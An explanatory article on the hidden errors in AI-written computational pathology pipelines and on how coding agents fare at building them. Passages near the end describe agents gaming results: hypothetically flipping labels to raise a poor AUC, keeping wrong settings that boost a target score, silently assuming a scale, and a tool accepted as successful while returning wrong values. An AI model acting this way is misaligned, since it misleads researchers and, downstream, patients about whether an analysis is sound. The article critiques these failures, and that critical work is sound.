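# Can AI-Written Analysis Code in Computational Pathology Be Trusted Without Expert Review?

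## What does a computational pathology pipeline do, and what would it mean to trust its code?

Computational pathology extracts measurements and predictions from digital images of tissue, often in combination with clinical or molecular records. A computational pathologist might count the immune cells in a tumour, or predict a patient's survival from how the tissue looks. The images come from routine work in hospital laboratories, where pathologists diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, distinguish the field from digital pathology, which covers the equipment and routines for scanning, storing and reviewing slides.

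Such an analysis runs as a pipeline, a chain of programs that each work on the output of the one before. Specialists used to write these programs. Language models can now write and run them, and the person who wanted the result may never read the code.

### One slide, from scanner to survival model

After a surgeon removes a breast tumour, laboratory staff fix the tissue in a formaldehyde solution, embed it in wax, cut sections 2 to 5 microns thick and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then digitises the glass slide as a whole-slide image, which is stored at several magnifications and often contains billions of pixels. A large sample scanned at 40× magnification is likely to exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and 10 gigabytes, according to *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026),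 a guide for computer scientists new to the field.

The pipeline opens this file and reads its scale in microns per pixel, the physical width of tissue that one pixel covers. Every later measurement depends on this number. Two scanners that both work at 40× can produce pixels of different widths, so magnification alone does not determine the scale. A square of 256 by 256 pixels is 128 microns wide at 0.5 microns per pixel but 64 microns wide at 0.25, where it covers a quarter of the area. *From Whole-slide Image to Biomarker Prediction* (El Nahhas, van Treeck and colleagues, 2023), a 25-step protocol with accompanying software called STAMP, tells users to rescan or skip any slide whose file lacks this number, and calls estimating it bad practice.

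Much of a scan shows bare glass, so the program next has to find the tissue. A simple brightness or colour threshold often works, but Dammak and colleagues warn that thresholds work poorly on fatty areas, which are common in breast tissue. The program then cuts the tissue into tiles, small squares that a model can process one at a time. *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (2020) reports a median of 10,320 tiles per slide and 280 million in all.

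Laboratories stain their slides differently, so many pipelines shift the colours of the tiles towards a common standard, a step called stain normalisation. *Deep learning inference of cell type-specific gene expression from breast tumor histopathology* includes this step because its slides came from several cohorts and were prepared by different methods. Miccolis, Ficarra and Lovino (2026), in *Practical guidelines for multiple instance learning in computational pathology*, deliberately left it out, arguing that recent models were trained on enough variety to handle differences in stain. Either choice is defensible, so a reviewer who finds the step missing cannot tell from the code alone whether somebody decided against it or forgot it.

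Each tile then goes through a pathology foundation model, a large neural network trained on many tissue images, whose outputs researchers reuse for other tasks. The model produces a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the tile. The breast cancer gene-expression work used 768 numbers per tile, while *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), which introduced the CLAM software, used 1,024. Foundation models also differ in the input they need. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis*, most took tiles 224 pixels wide and one took tiles 448 pixels wide, at scales from 0.5 to about 2.3 microns per pixel, with pixel values normalised as each model required.

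Some pipelines count cells instead. They outline the nuclei, sort them by type and report a density. In breast cancer, they often measure the density of lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell) in the stroma (the supporting tissue around the tumour), because it is associated with prognosis.

Survival times are recorded per patient, not per tile, so the pipeline must pool thousands of feature vectors, sometimes from several slides, into one score per patient. A second, smaller model usually does this and learns in training how much weight to give each tile. To link the slides to the medical record, El Nahhas and colleagues use two spreadsheets, one matching each patient identifier to the names of the slide files and the other matching it to the clinical data.

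The last steps in the pipeline are fitting and testing the model. The breast cancer part of the survival study by Miccolis and colleagues had 2,845 slides from 1,098 patients. They split the patients into training and test sets in five different ways, and kept all of a patient's slides in the same set each time so that no model was tested on a patient it had been trained on. At last contact, 946 of the patients were still alive, which leaves 152 deaths to learn from. They scored the models with the concordance index, which is calculated from pairs of patients where it is known who died first. The index is the share of those pairs in which that patient had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

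The breast cancer scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on the combination of models, so a faulty pipeline that scores 0.60 looks much like a sound one. El Nahhas and colleagues also call for a test on an external cohort, which consists of patients from a separate source whose data were not used in training.

### What a coding agent does that a chatbot does not

Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* that a chatbot takes a message, returns text and waits for the next message. If the text contains code, the user has to run it and send back the error message when it fails. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and revises the code, with little or no human input. It can do this because the software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools, memory and permission to act.

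*NOVA* (Vaidya, Meissen and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent of this kind for tissue images. A language model writes Python code, an interpreter runs it, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, up to a limit of 20 rounds. The same language model averaged 0 on the paper's 90 pathology tasks when it could only write code, and 0.269 out of 1 when it could also run and revise it. But the loop also lets an early error spread to later steps, as Ngo and colleagues note. And since error messages prompt much of the revision, a mistake that triggers no error message can remain through all 20 rounds.

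AI-written code appeals to pathologists because existing toolkits are hard to use without programming skills. These toolkits already bundle the standard stages. In *MOSAIC* (2026), for example, TRIDENT handles everything from finding tissue to computing slide-level features. But most toolkits are code libraries, and in *TIAgent*, Rao, Eastwood and colleagues (2026) call the expertise needed to use them a considerable barrier for pathologists. The STAMP protocol lowered the barrier in 2023 with ready-made commands and a settings file, but its users still need the command line, and Python for some model settings.

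An agent can carry out an analysis from a one-sentence request in English. When asked for the lymphocyte density in the stroma of a breast tumour, TIAgent drew up a six-step plan, waited for the user's approval, assembled the operations from a fixed catalogue and produced a density map. *CellDX AI Autopilot* (2026) describes a conversational agent that guides a pathologist through training and deploying a new classifier.

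Some clinicians and biomedical researchers already work this way without a fixed catalogue. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) describes a protein-analysis platform that a researcher built with four prompts in under ten minutes. It also describes a planning tool for laser eye surgery that ophthalmologists developed from data on 1,268 eyes entirely by prompting.

Agents in late 2026 are much stronger programmers than the model in the NOVA experiment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long humans take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot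 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and the update finds some abilities still growing exponentially. Progress is less even on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The same article reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. A pathology pipeline involves both kinds of task, such as reading the scale from a file, which has a checkable answer, and deciding which patients belong in the study, which is largely a matter of judgment.

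### What "the code works" can mean

Suppose the agent reports a lymphocyte density for the breast tumour. Someone who says the code works might mean that it runs, that it computes what the user asked for, or that the requested measurement answers the medical question. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Users can easily tell that the code runs because it produces the expected kind of file without an error message. In the STAMP protocol, a completed run is only the start of quality control. The user then opens and inspects a sample of the processed images.

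To compute what the user asked for, the code must count only lymphocytes, only within the tumour's stroma, and calculate their density at the slide's true scale. When Rao and colleagues test language models, they measure whether a generated workflow runs separately from whether it contains the right operation with the right settings, which they judge against a workflow that a person built by hand.

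A silent error lets code run without an error message and produce output in the expected format, but with wrong values. Finding one usually requires comparing the output with something from outside the code, such as a reference value, which is a known correct output for a fixed input. Benchmarks rely on ground truth, the answer that scorers accept as correct. The ground truth for the NOVA tasks came from expert annotations, patients' diagnoses and human-written code, so people had already done the checking that the benchmark automates.

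Code can also do exactly what the user asked without answering the medical question. An excess of the protein HER2 in breast cancer cells guides the choice of treatment. Dammak and colleagues point out that precursor lesions, which have not yet become invasive cancer, often overproduce HER2 too, but that this has no diagnostic relevance. If a slide contains both invasive cancer and precursor lesions, code that correctly averages HER2 staining across the whole slide will include cells that should have been left out.

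In a subtler example from the STAMP protocol, El Nahhas and colleagues trained a model to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, and compared disease-free survival between the patients it labelled unstable and the rest. The log-rank test, a standard comparison of survival curves, gave p = 0.04, which is significant by convention. But the same comparison using the patients' actual instability status gave p = 0.80. The group labelled unstable also did worse, although early-stage patients with this feature usually do better. The analysis covered 80 patients and only seven events, and they tell readers to draw no clinical conclusion from it. This result could arise without a bug, so the code would pass tests that compare it with its specification, and a hurried reader would conclude that the model had found a new prognostic marker.

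### Trust for which use, and in whose judgment

To trust analysis code is to act on its output without first redoing the work, and the evidence needed depends on how the output will be used. In exploration, a researcher is looking for ideas, and a wrong number does limited harm as long as an independent analysis follows before anyone else relies on it. The harm is mostly wasted time, plus real patterns that faulty code hides and nobody goes back to find. Once a finding is published, other groups build on it, often with no practical way to see how the numbers were produced, so the analysis has to be correct and repeatable before publication.

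When a pipeline's output guides a patient's treatment, a wrong value can lead to the wrong drug, so the evidence that the pipeline works has to come from testing the exact program that produced the value. This requires a locked pipeline, meaning that developers fix its code, model weights, settings and software versions before they validate it. An agent that writes new code for every case cannot meet this requirement, but developers can lock code that an agent wrote once.

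Alqheedan and Alzughaibi also propose matching scrutiny to how software is used, with four risk tiers for clinical software that people build by prompting. Under their scheme, a clinician's personal study aid is in the lowest tier, while any tool that handles identifiable health information needs an engineer as co-developer. If a clinician may act on a tool's treatment recommendation without verifying it independently, an engineering team should write and validate the code, with the clinician specifying the requirements. The tiers cover privacy as well as wrong answers, so exploratory work on identifiable records ranks higher than its effect on patients alone would suggest. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi have applied the scheme to four published tools but have not tested whether it makes software safer.

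Few systems have come close to clinical use. Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Pathology*, reviewed more than 700 papers and found that pathologists had validated very few of the tools in a clinical setting. Lu and colleagues (August 2026) found no agentic system with regulatory clearance for autonomous diagnosis.

Expert review means review by a domain expert, someone qualified to judge the analysis. Which expert is qualified depends on the error. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, would notice that the HER2 average included precursor lesions. A computational pathologist, who builds and tests image-analysis pipelines, would notice tiles at the wrong scale for the foundation model. A biostatistician, who designs and checks statistical analyses of health data, would object to a survival claim based on seven events.

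Few people can do all of this work, so El Nahhas and colleagues divide it between a clinician and an engineer. The clinician leads in framing the question and interpreting the results, and the engineer leads the computation in between. They estimate that, with their ready-made software, the engineer needs 6 to 17 hours of hands-on work and the clinician needs two to four weeks, so a coding agent takes over the part that was already shorter.

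## How can code return outputs of the right shape and still be wrong?

The computation that a coding agent takes over from the engineer is mostly arithmetic on arrays, which are tables of numbers with a fixed number of rows and columns. If two arrays have incompatible sizes, the program stops with an error message. If the sizes are compatible, it keeps running whatever numbers the arrays contain, so a mistake that changes only the values can go undetected.

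### The architecture fixes the length

A foundation model converts an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers whose length the model's designers choose before training. A tumour, a patch of bare glass and a holiday photograph therefore all produce vectors of the same length. LazySlide, a Python library for analysing slides, lists vector lengths of 1,024 for the pathology model UNI, 512 for CONCH, 1,536 for UNI2 and 2,560 for Virchow2. Checking the length would catch some mix-ups between models, but not one between UNI and MUSK, which also returns 1,024 numbers.

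The size of the input offers little more protection. The Mahmood Lab's example code for UNI first resizes each tile to 224 pixels, so a tile of the wrong size reaches the model at the right size, with its contents stretched or shrunk. A test of shape and data type passes in all these cases. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025) checked only that the code had run and that MUSK's features had the right shape and data type.

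### Wrong pixel values

A slide file stores each pixel as a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Before a model receives a tile, the code usually divides each value by 255, subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x/255 − μ) / σ

This is input normalisation, which is separate from stain normalisation. *Adapters Strike Back* (2024), a paper on adapting image models to new tasks, describes two common sets of constants. The first is calculated from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for red. The second, named after the Inception family of networks, uses 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation.

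A red value of 200 divided by 255 is 0.784. Normalising this with the ImageNet constants gives (0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 1.31, while the Inception constants give (0.784 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.57. Both numbers look plausible, but for a model trained with the ImageNet constants, 0.57 corresponds to a red value of 157. The same mistake changes black to 65 and white to 182, so the tile loses more than half its contrast and the bare glass turns grey. If a model trained with the Inception constants is given ImageNet-normalised input instead, the 200 becomes 294, which is above the maximum pixel value of 255.

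UNI needs the ImageNet normalization constants, while MUSK needs the Inception constants and tiles 384 pixels wide, according to its model page, *MUSK* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The function that loads CONCH also returns the matching preparation step, so an agent doesn't have to choose the settings. The risk is that an agent will write one preparation function for several models and prepare the images incorrectly for at least one of them.

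Output settings can also change every number. CONCH, a model trained to match tissue images with text, can return a tile's features before or after a projection, a matrix multiplication that maps them into a space shared with text. Another setting scales the vector so that its squared entries add up to 1. The vector has 512 numbers whichever settings are used. Matching tiles to text requires both steps, but CONCH's developers recommend neither for slide-level models. *CONCH embeddings for CAMELYON16 dataset*, a public set of features for 399 slides, keeps the projected and unprojected versions in separate folders for this reason. LazySlide returns CONCH's projected features by default. It also switches on MUSK's projection head, which Xiang and colleagues leave off in their example for encoding images.

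An agent that changes libraries or reads the wrong folder gets features meant for a different task. These features still describe the tissue, so a slide model trained on them may perform only slightly worse, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

Colour order can also make the values wrong. Most software stores red first, but OpenCV, a popular image library, stores blue first. If code written for one order receives the other, a pink pixel with values 230, 150 and 190 becomes 190, 150 and 230, which is lilac. The stained nuclei and surrounding tissue then no longer have the colours the model learned.

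The measurements of this mistake come from everyday photographs. *MLModelScope* (2020), a paper on a platform for testing models, notes that the wrong colour order causes misclassification only of images defined by their colours, and that preprocessing errors are hard to debug when they affect a small part of the inputs. *ML-EXray* (2021) found that a mismatched normalisation range could easily reduce accuracy by up to 20%. Rotating the image by 90 degrees reduced it by 21% to 39%, but that result hardly applies to tissue, which has no correct orientation on a slide. Colour may well matter more for stained tissue than for photographs.

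### Wrong scale and wrong place

Suppose a program finds 20 lymphocytes in a tile of 256 by 256 pixels. At 0.25 microns per pixel, the tile is 64 microns wide and covers about 0.0041 square millimetres, so the density is about 4,880 cells per square millimetre. At 0.5 microns per pixel, the tile is 128 microns wide, and the same 20 cells give a density of about 1,220. A twofold error in scale causes a fourfold error in density because area grows with the square of width. Similarly, a scale that is 13% too large makes the density 22% too low.

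This error often begins when code takes the scale from the magnification label. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach slides from several hospitals, calls that label unreliable. Its code reads the microns per pixel of each slide and cuts every tile to cover 128 microns of tissue. Some files carry no usable scale. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, used such files from a public archive called HISTAI, read them at the 20× that the archive states, and reported doing so. El Nahhas and colleagues would have skipped such slides. An agent that assumes 0.5 microns per pixel without reporting it may produce identical numbers, but people who use the results will not know that it chose the scale.

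A wrong scale also changes the input to a foundation model, and the harm depends on the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models at scales from 0.25 to 2.0 microns per pixel. H-Optimus-0, Phikon-v2 and H0-mini did well between 0.25 and 0.5 and became substantially worse towards 2.0, while Atlas was stronger between 1.0 and 2.0. In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), models tended to grade cancers better at 10× than at 40×, although the pathologist consulted for the study considered 40× the most convenient for grading. So a pipeline can score higher because it reads slides at an unintended scale.

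Code can also read the wrong part of the slide. A whole-slide image is stored at several magnifications, called levels, and level 0 is the highest. According to the TRIDENT toolkit's *API Reference*, users specify a region's location, level and size as separate values. The location is usually given in level 0 pixels, whichever level the program reads.

A program may look for tissue on a copy of the slide that is 16 times smaller than level 0 in each dimension. A tumour at column 3,000 and row 2,000 of the copy is then at column 48,000 and row 32,000 of the original. If the program doesn't multiply the coordinates by 16, all its tiles come from the top left corner, 1/256 of the slide's area, but their size and number are still correct. If that corner is bare glass, the final model will do no better than guessing, and someone will probably investigate. If the copy is only two times smaller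 in each dimension, the same mistake takes tiles from a quarter of the slide, which may well hold some tumour, and the pipeline returns a weaker version of the true result.

### Wrong patients, outcomes and survival times

The errors described so far distort the images. Other errors occur when code sorts patients into groups or links them to their records, and understanding these requires no knowledge of pixels.

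Data leakage means that information from the test set reaches the model during training. In pathology it usually happens when a program splits tiles or slides at random instead of by patient. Hernandez and colleagues trained their models on BRACS, a public collection of 547 breast slides from 189 patients, or nearly three slides per patient. If a program randomly assigns 80% of slides to training, a test slide from a patient with three slides has a 96% chance of having at least one of the patient's other slides in the training set. With thousands of tiles per slide, a random split of tiles makes overlap practically certain. The model can then score well by recognising a patient's tissue, staining and scanner, but fail on new patients. Hernandez and colleagues kept each patient's slides together for that reason.

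How much data must be kept out of training depends on the claim being tested. In *CellPath-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about seven million cells to test how well foundation models tell cell types apart. They held out regions of a slide, then whole tissue sections, then whole organs, each time excluding every cell of the held-out unit from training. Passing only the first test supports claims only about other parts of slides used in training. The stomach study held out one hospital at a time, which is the relevant test for a model that will be used at other hospitals. Leakage can also occur before the split, for instance when code uses all patients to pick the features most strongly related to survival and only then sets some patients aside for testing.

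Linking slides to clinical records can also go wrong in simpler ways. Płoński (2026), in *AI Generated Code Looked Right, but the Data Was Wrong*, asked the AI data analyst he was developing to load a diabetes dataset. It wrote an ordinary command, which ran without an error and produced a table with the expected 768 rows and 9 columns, but the table listed 148 pregnancies for the first patient. An extra comma in the file had led the program to treat the first value in each row as a row label. This shifted the other values one column to the left, so glucose appeared under pregnancies. Płoński noticed the error, and so did the AI when a second prompt asked it to inspect the output. If the misplaced value had been plausible, such as 6, neither would have had that clue.

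In a pathology study, the link between a slide and its patient is often a text identifier. Two files may write it differently, or code may match rows by their order after one table has been sorted. The effects vary:

- If a fifth of the patients receive a random other patient's outcome, a real correlation shrinks by about a fifth.
- If one hospital's identifiers fail to match and the program drops them, the study quietly becomes a study of the remaining hospitals.
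- If the link repeats a patient's record once per slide and the test treats each row as a separate person, chance differences look significant. With three slides each, a difference with p = 0.23 becomes one with p = 0.04.

Code can reverse outcome labels. The label files in the stomach study use 0 for malignant and 1 for normal, the opposite of the usual convention. Code that assumed the usual convention would train without errors but report the probability of normal tissue as the probability of cancer. Its accuracy would be just as high, because the training and test labels would both be reversed. In the survival data for the 1,098 breast cancer patients studied by Miccolis and colleagues, reversing the label for death would turn 152 deaths into 946. The model would then learn to predict which living patients had the shortest follow-up, and doing this well would raise its concordance index.

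A suspiciously low score can also occur when the labels are correct and the model fails. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their models to slides from a second hospital, the models tended to rank benign overgrowths above atypical ones, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.41. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The labels came from a pathologist's original diagnoses and were right. The comparison included only 19 slides. An agent that flipped the labels to "correct" the result would have reported an AUC of up to 0.79 for models that had failed.

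Even with correct codes, survival times need special treatment because some are censored, meaning that the patient was alive at last contact and is known only to have survived at least that long. Suppose two of five patients die, after 2 and 4 years, and the other three are alive at last contact after 3, 5 and 6 years. The standard Kaplan–Meier method counts each patient as at risk until death or last contact, and estimates survival just after the four-year death as 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. If the code drops the three censored patients, the estimate falls to 0%. If it counts last contact as death, the estimate is 40%. The code returns a well-formed survival curve in all three cases.

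### How far features and accuracy move

Hernandez and colleagues made two of these errors themselves and published their results from before and after correcting them. They used four foundation models to sort breast slides into benign, atypical (abnormal cells that are not yet cancer) and malignant. Their first version read tiles at 0.571 microns per pixel, although Bioptimus, which makes H-optimus-1, specifies 0.5 for that model. It also normalised the tiles for all four models with H-optimus-1's constants, which were wrong for the other three. They then repeated the work at 0.505 microns per pixel with each model's own recipe.

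The table compares how well the faulty and corrected versions recognise atypical slides. F1 combines the share of atypical slides that a model finds with the share of its "atypical" labels that are correct.

| Foundation model | AUC on BRACS, faulty → corrected | AUC at second hospital | F1 at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.42 → 0.28 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.04 → 0.14 |
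| Prov-GigaPath | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.20 |
| UNI2 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.05 |

On BRACS, the dataset on which the team had trained the models, the AUC differed by at most 0.01 between the two versions, too little to show which was faulty. At the second hospital, the faulty version had the higher AUC for all four models. Chance may account for much of that, since the hospital supplied only 15 atypical slides. The effects of the errors are also hard to separate, except for H-optimus-1, where the constants were already correct and only the tiling changed.

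The stability on BRACS is less reassuring than it looks because the team trained new slide-level models on each version's features, so these models could adapt to distorted inputs. If an agent at another laboratory rewrites the preparation step and then applies a published model to the new features, that model is already trained and can't adapt. Results like those on BRACS are little guide to how much the error would reduce the model's performance.

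Rescanning the same tissue better shows how a finished foundation model responds when the pixels change but the biology does not. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) compared features of identical tissue from different scanners and stains, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.547 for UNI, 0.777 for Virchow2 and 0.933 for HERO, the team's own model. They also report the Robustness Index, introduced in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). The index is high when the tiles with features most similar to a given tile's share its biology and come from other hospitals. On a set of breast cancer slides, it ranged from 0.836 for HERO down to 0.019 for Phikon-v2, for which almost none of the nearest tiles met both conditions.

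Such shifts can make the final result much worse. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained programs to find dividing cells in breast tumours. When trained on images from a single scanner, the programs' F1 averaged 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from a different one. Those programs predate today's foundation models, but *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found the same problem in the newer models.

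Often a model still ranks patients well, but its cut-off no longer classifies them correctly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AUCs stayed largely stable when identical slides were scanned on different scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) suggests that this happens because a change of scanner seems to move all feature vectors by roughly the same amount in the same direction. If every score rises by 0.2, the order of the patients stays the same, but many of them cross a threshold of 0.5.

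Hernandez and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem at the second hospital. They had set a threshold to catch at least 94% of slides with atypia or worse. On BRACS, it correctly cleared about half of the benign slides. At the hospital, it still caught nearly all the lesions but cleared only 0% to 7% of the benign slides, so it flagged almost everything. The shift was uneven because benign slides moved closer to lesions, and the ranking of benign against atypical slides also got worse. Matching the mean and spread of each feature to BRACS recovered only 2 to 5 percentage points for three of the models, which suggests that a simple correction for the offset will not always be enough.

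Stain normalisation can have little effect on prediction but a large effect on other outputs. *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) found no meaningful effect on accuracy with the best pathology models of the time. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) grouped breast cancer tiles into clusters and looked for the genes linked to them. The analysis recovered five or six of six known cancer genes with or without stain normalisation, but the clusters themselves changed almost completely, with an agreement of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. A list of genes from this pipeline would be fairly safe, but a figure of "tissue types" would depend on a step that a reader might never ask about.

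### Noise, false findings and good scores

An error that affects patients at random, or all of them equally, tends to blur real differences or leave them unchanged. But if the error is more common in some hospitals, years or outcomes than in others, it can produce a difference where none exists.

In the lymphocyte density example, suppose the slides come from two hospitals and the true density at both is 1,220 cells per square millimetre. Hospital A scans at 0.5 microns per pixel and hospital B at 0.25, but the code uses 0.5 for both. A tile from hospital B covers a quarter of the area the code uses and holds about 5 lymphocytes instead of 20, so the code calculates a density of 305. If hospital B treats more advanced cancers, low density will appear to predict death. Many pathologists would find that believable, and the p-value could be very small. If both hospitals had scanned at 0.25,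 the code would have underestimated every density by the same factor, and the false association would not have appeared.

The same distinction runs through the other errors.

| Silent error | Common cause | If it affects all patients alike | If it differs between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong normalisation constants | One preparation function for several models | Distorted features, to which a newly trained model may adapt | Features reflect how each batch was prepared |
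| Wrong scale | A default value or magnification label | All densities off by one factor, ranking intact | Hospitals differ in density when their tissue does not |
| Swapped colour channels | Libraries with different colour orders | Weaker or distorted features | One batch looks like a separate tissue type |
| Wrong slide level | A missing multiplication | Tiles of glass or arbitrary tissue, weaker signal | File formats pass for biology |
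| Data leakage | A random split of tiles or slides | Test score too high | Traits of patients or hospitals pass for biology |
| Misjoined identifiers | Different formats, or matching by row order | Real associations shrink | Lost or repeated patients bias the comparison |
| Reversed outcome codes | 0 stands for the disease or the death | Effects point the wrong way, or follow-up replaces survival | The hospital appears to determine the outcome |
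| Mishandled censoring | Last contact counted as death, or living patients dropped | Survival too low | The group with shorter follow-up appears to die sooner |

Two errors can also combine. Suppose that one hospital joined a study recently, so its patients have at most two years of follow-up, and that the code counts last contact as death. All of that hospital's patients would then appear to die within two years. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which of two hospitals a single tile came from with an AUC of 1.00, even when the tile showed only fat. A survival model could therefore learn to identify the hospital from traces of its scanner and predict early death for its patients. It would do well on new patients from the same hospitals, so splitting the data by patient would not reveal the mistake.

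A high score can therefore accompany a false finding, and with leakage or a hospital effect, the error is the reason the score is high. Scores also hide noise because they average over many cases, so a preparation error that ruined the rarest class would barely lower the average. On the three-way task, the corrected models of Hernandez and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, comparable to published results. But their F1 was only 0.40 to 0.43 for atypical slides and 0.15 to 0.23 for atypical ductal hyperplasia, a diagnosis that often leads to surgery.

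Coding agents add another difficulty because they revise code in response to results. Hernandez and colleagues raised the F1 for atypical slides by 0.15 on the official BRACS split by changing only the rule for when to stop training. The AUC did not clearly change, and the gain disappeared when they tested on other splits of the same data. An agent told to improve that F1 would have kept the new rule, and an agent told to improve the AUC at the second hospital would have kept the wrong constants.

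## How well do agents do when asked to build pathology pipelines?

Most of the errors described so far come from pipelines that people wrote. Three research teams have tested agents on the same kind of work, and the agents did worse when the instructions were less specific. The ToolMaker agent built five of six pathology tools to its testers' standard when a person specified the software and the exact output. The NOVA agent earned just under half the marks when it had to work out for itself how to answer questions about slides. Agents in the ACP-Bench test were given whole analysis goals and rarely completed one from start to finish. The tests also used different models and scoring, so the instructions may not be the only cause.

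### Turning published code into a working tool

Wölflein and colleagues built ToolMaker to let agents install and run the public code that comes with many research papers. The user supplies a one-sentence task description, the address of the code repository, and a list of inputs with an example value for each. ToolMaker returns a Python function that performs the task and a container, which is a sealed copy of all the software the function needs.

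An agent first installs the software by following the repository's documentation, and ToolMaker saves this clean state to return to later. The agent then explores the code, and a language model writes a plan and turns it into a function. ToolMaker runs the function on the example inputs, and the model judges whether the run succeeded. If it judges that the run failed, an agent looks for the cause, the model rewrites the function, and a summary of the attempt goes into the next round. GPT-4o handled most of these steps, while o1-mini wrote the plans and the code. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but how the tools failed is still informative.

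The model judges a run by checking for error messages and whether the result is plausible for the task. It has no reference value because the example does not include the right answer, and a wrong list of 512 decimal numbers looks about as plausible as a correct one. The agent's instructions for exploring the repository also forbid reading image files, whereas El Nahhas and colleagues have human users open a sample of the processed images.

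Wölflein and colleagues tested the finished tools on TM-Bench, a benchmark they wrote with 15 tasks, six of them in pathology. They ran each tool on two or three new sets of inputs, called test calls, and applied unit tests to what it returned. A unit test is a short program that checks one property of an output, such as its length. The agent sees none of the benchmark's 42 test calls or 124 unit tests while it works. A tool counts as correct only if it passes every test.

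ToolMaker built 12 of the 15 tools correctly, at an average cost of $0.94 each. OpenHands, then a leading agent for repairing software, built 3 of the 15 with GPT-4o, including one of the six pathology tools. Almost half of its tools failed because the installation script crashed.

Retries helped ToolMaker succeed at one task even though the request left out a step. The tool it built had to train a classifier with the STAMP software from a folder of slides, a clinical table and the name of the biomarker to predict. The request did not mention that STAMP must extract features before training, but ToolMaker worked this out during nine rounds of correction. A missing step like this tends to stop a program with an error message, which the agent could use to find the problem.

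Wölflein and colleagues repeated the test with a summary of each research paper added to the prompts, and again with o3-mini in place of GPT-4o. The number of correct tools fell to 11 in the first repeat and 9 in the second. The table shows the unit tests that ToolMaker's pathology tools passed in each set-up.

| Pathology task | What the tests check, besides whether the tool ran | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with paper summary | o3-mini |
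|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract CONCH features from a tile | Length, type and values | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Extract UNI features from a tile | Length, type and values | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Extract MUSK features from a tile | Length and type | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Extract features from slides with STAMP | Number of slides; existence, shape and type of files | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
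| Train a classifier with STAMP | Existence of the model file, number of parameters | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Test a biomarker against survival | Type of the results, p-value | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Only the CONCH, UNI and biomarker tasks check the numbers the analysis is meant to produce. A tool could pass the MUSK task even if it prepared its tiles for UNI instead of MUSK.

The STAMP tests have the same weakness. For the extraction task, they check how many slides the tool processed and whether the feature files have the right shape. For the training task, they check that a model file exists and contains the expected number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). If the code gave every patient another patient's biomarker status, the model would have the same number of parameters and the tool would still pass. Wölflein and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests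 does not guarantee correct results in every situation, and that clinical research would need domain experts to oversee the work.

A tool can pass a test of its output files' shape even when those files are missing. OpenHands's tool for extracting STAMP features failed the tests that checked whether it ran and whether its output files existed, but it passed the test that checked whether those files had the correct shape and type, presumably because an empty folder contains no file of the wrong shape.

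### Right format, wrong numbers

The CONCH tool that ToolMaker built with o3-mini passed six of its nine tests, but none of its three test calls succeeded. Each call had three tests, one for whether the tool ran, one for the length and type of the list it returned, and one for the values. Since only three tests failed and no call passed all of its tests, each call failed exactly one. A crash would have caused all three to fail, and a list of the wrong length would be unlikely to match the reference values, so the tool almost certainly ran and returned 512 numbers in the right format but with the wrong values. ToolMaker had stopped after two rounds of correction, when the model accepted the output.

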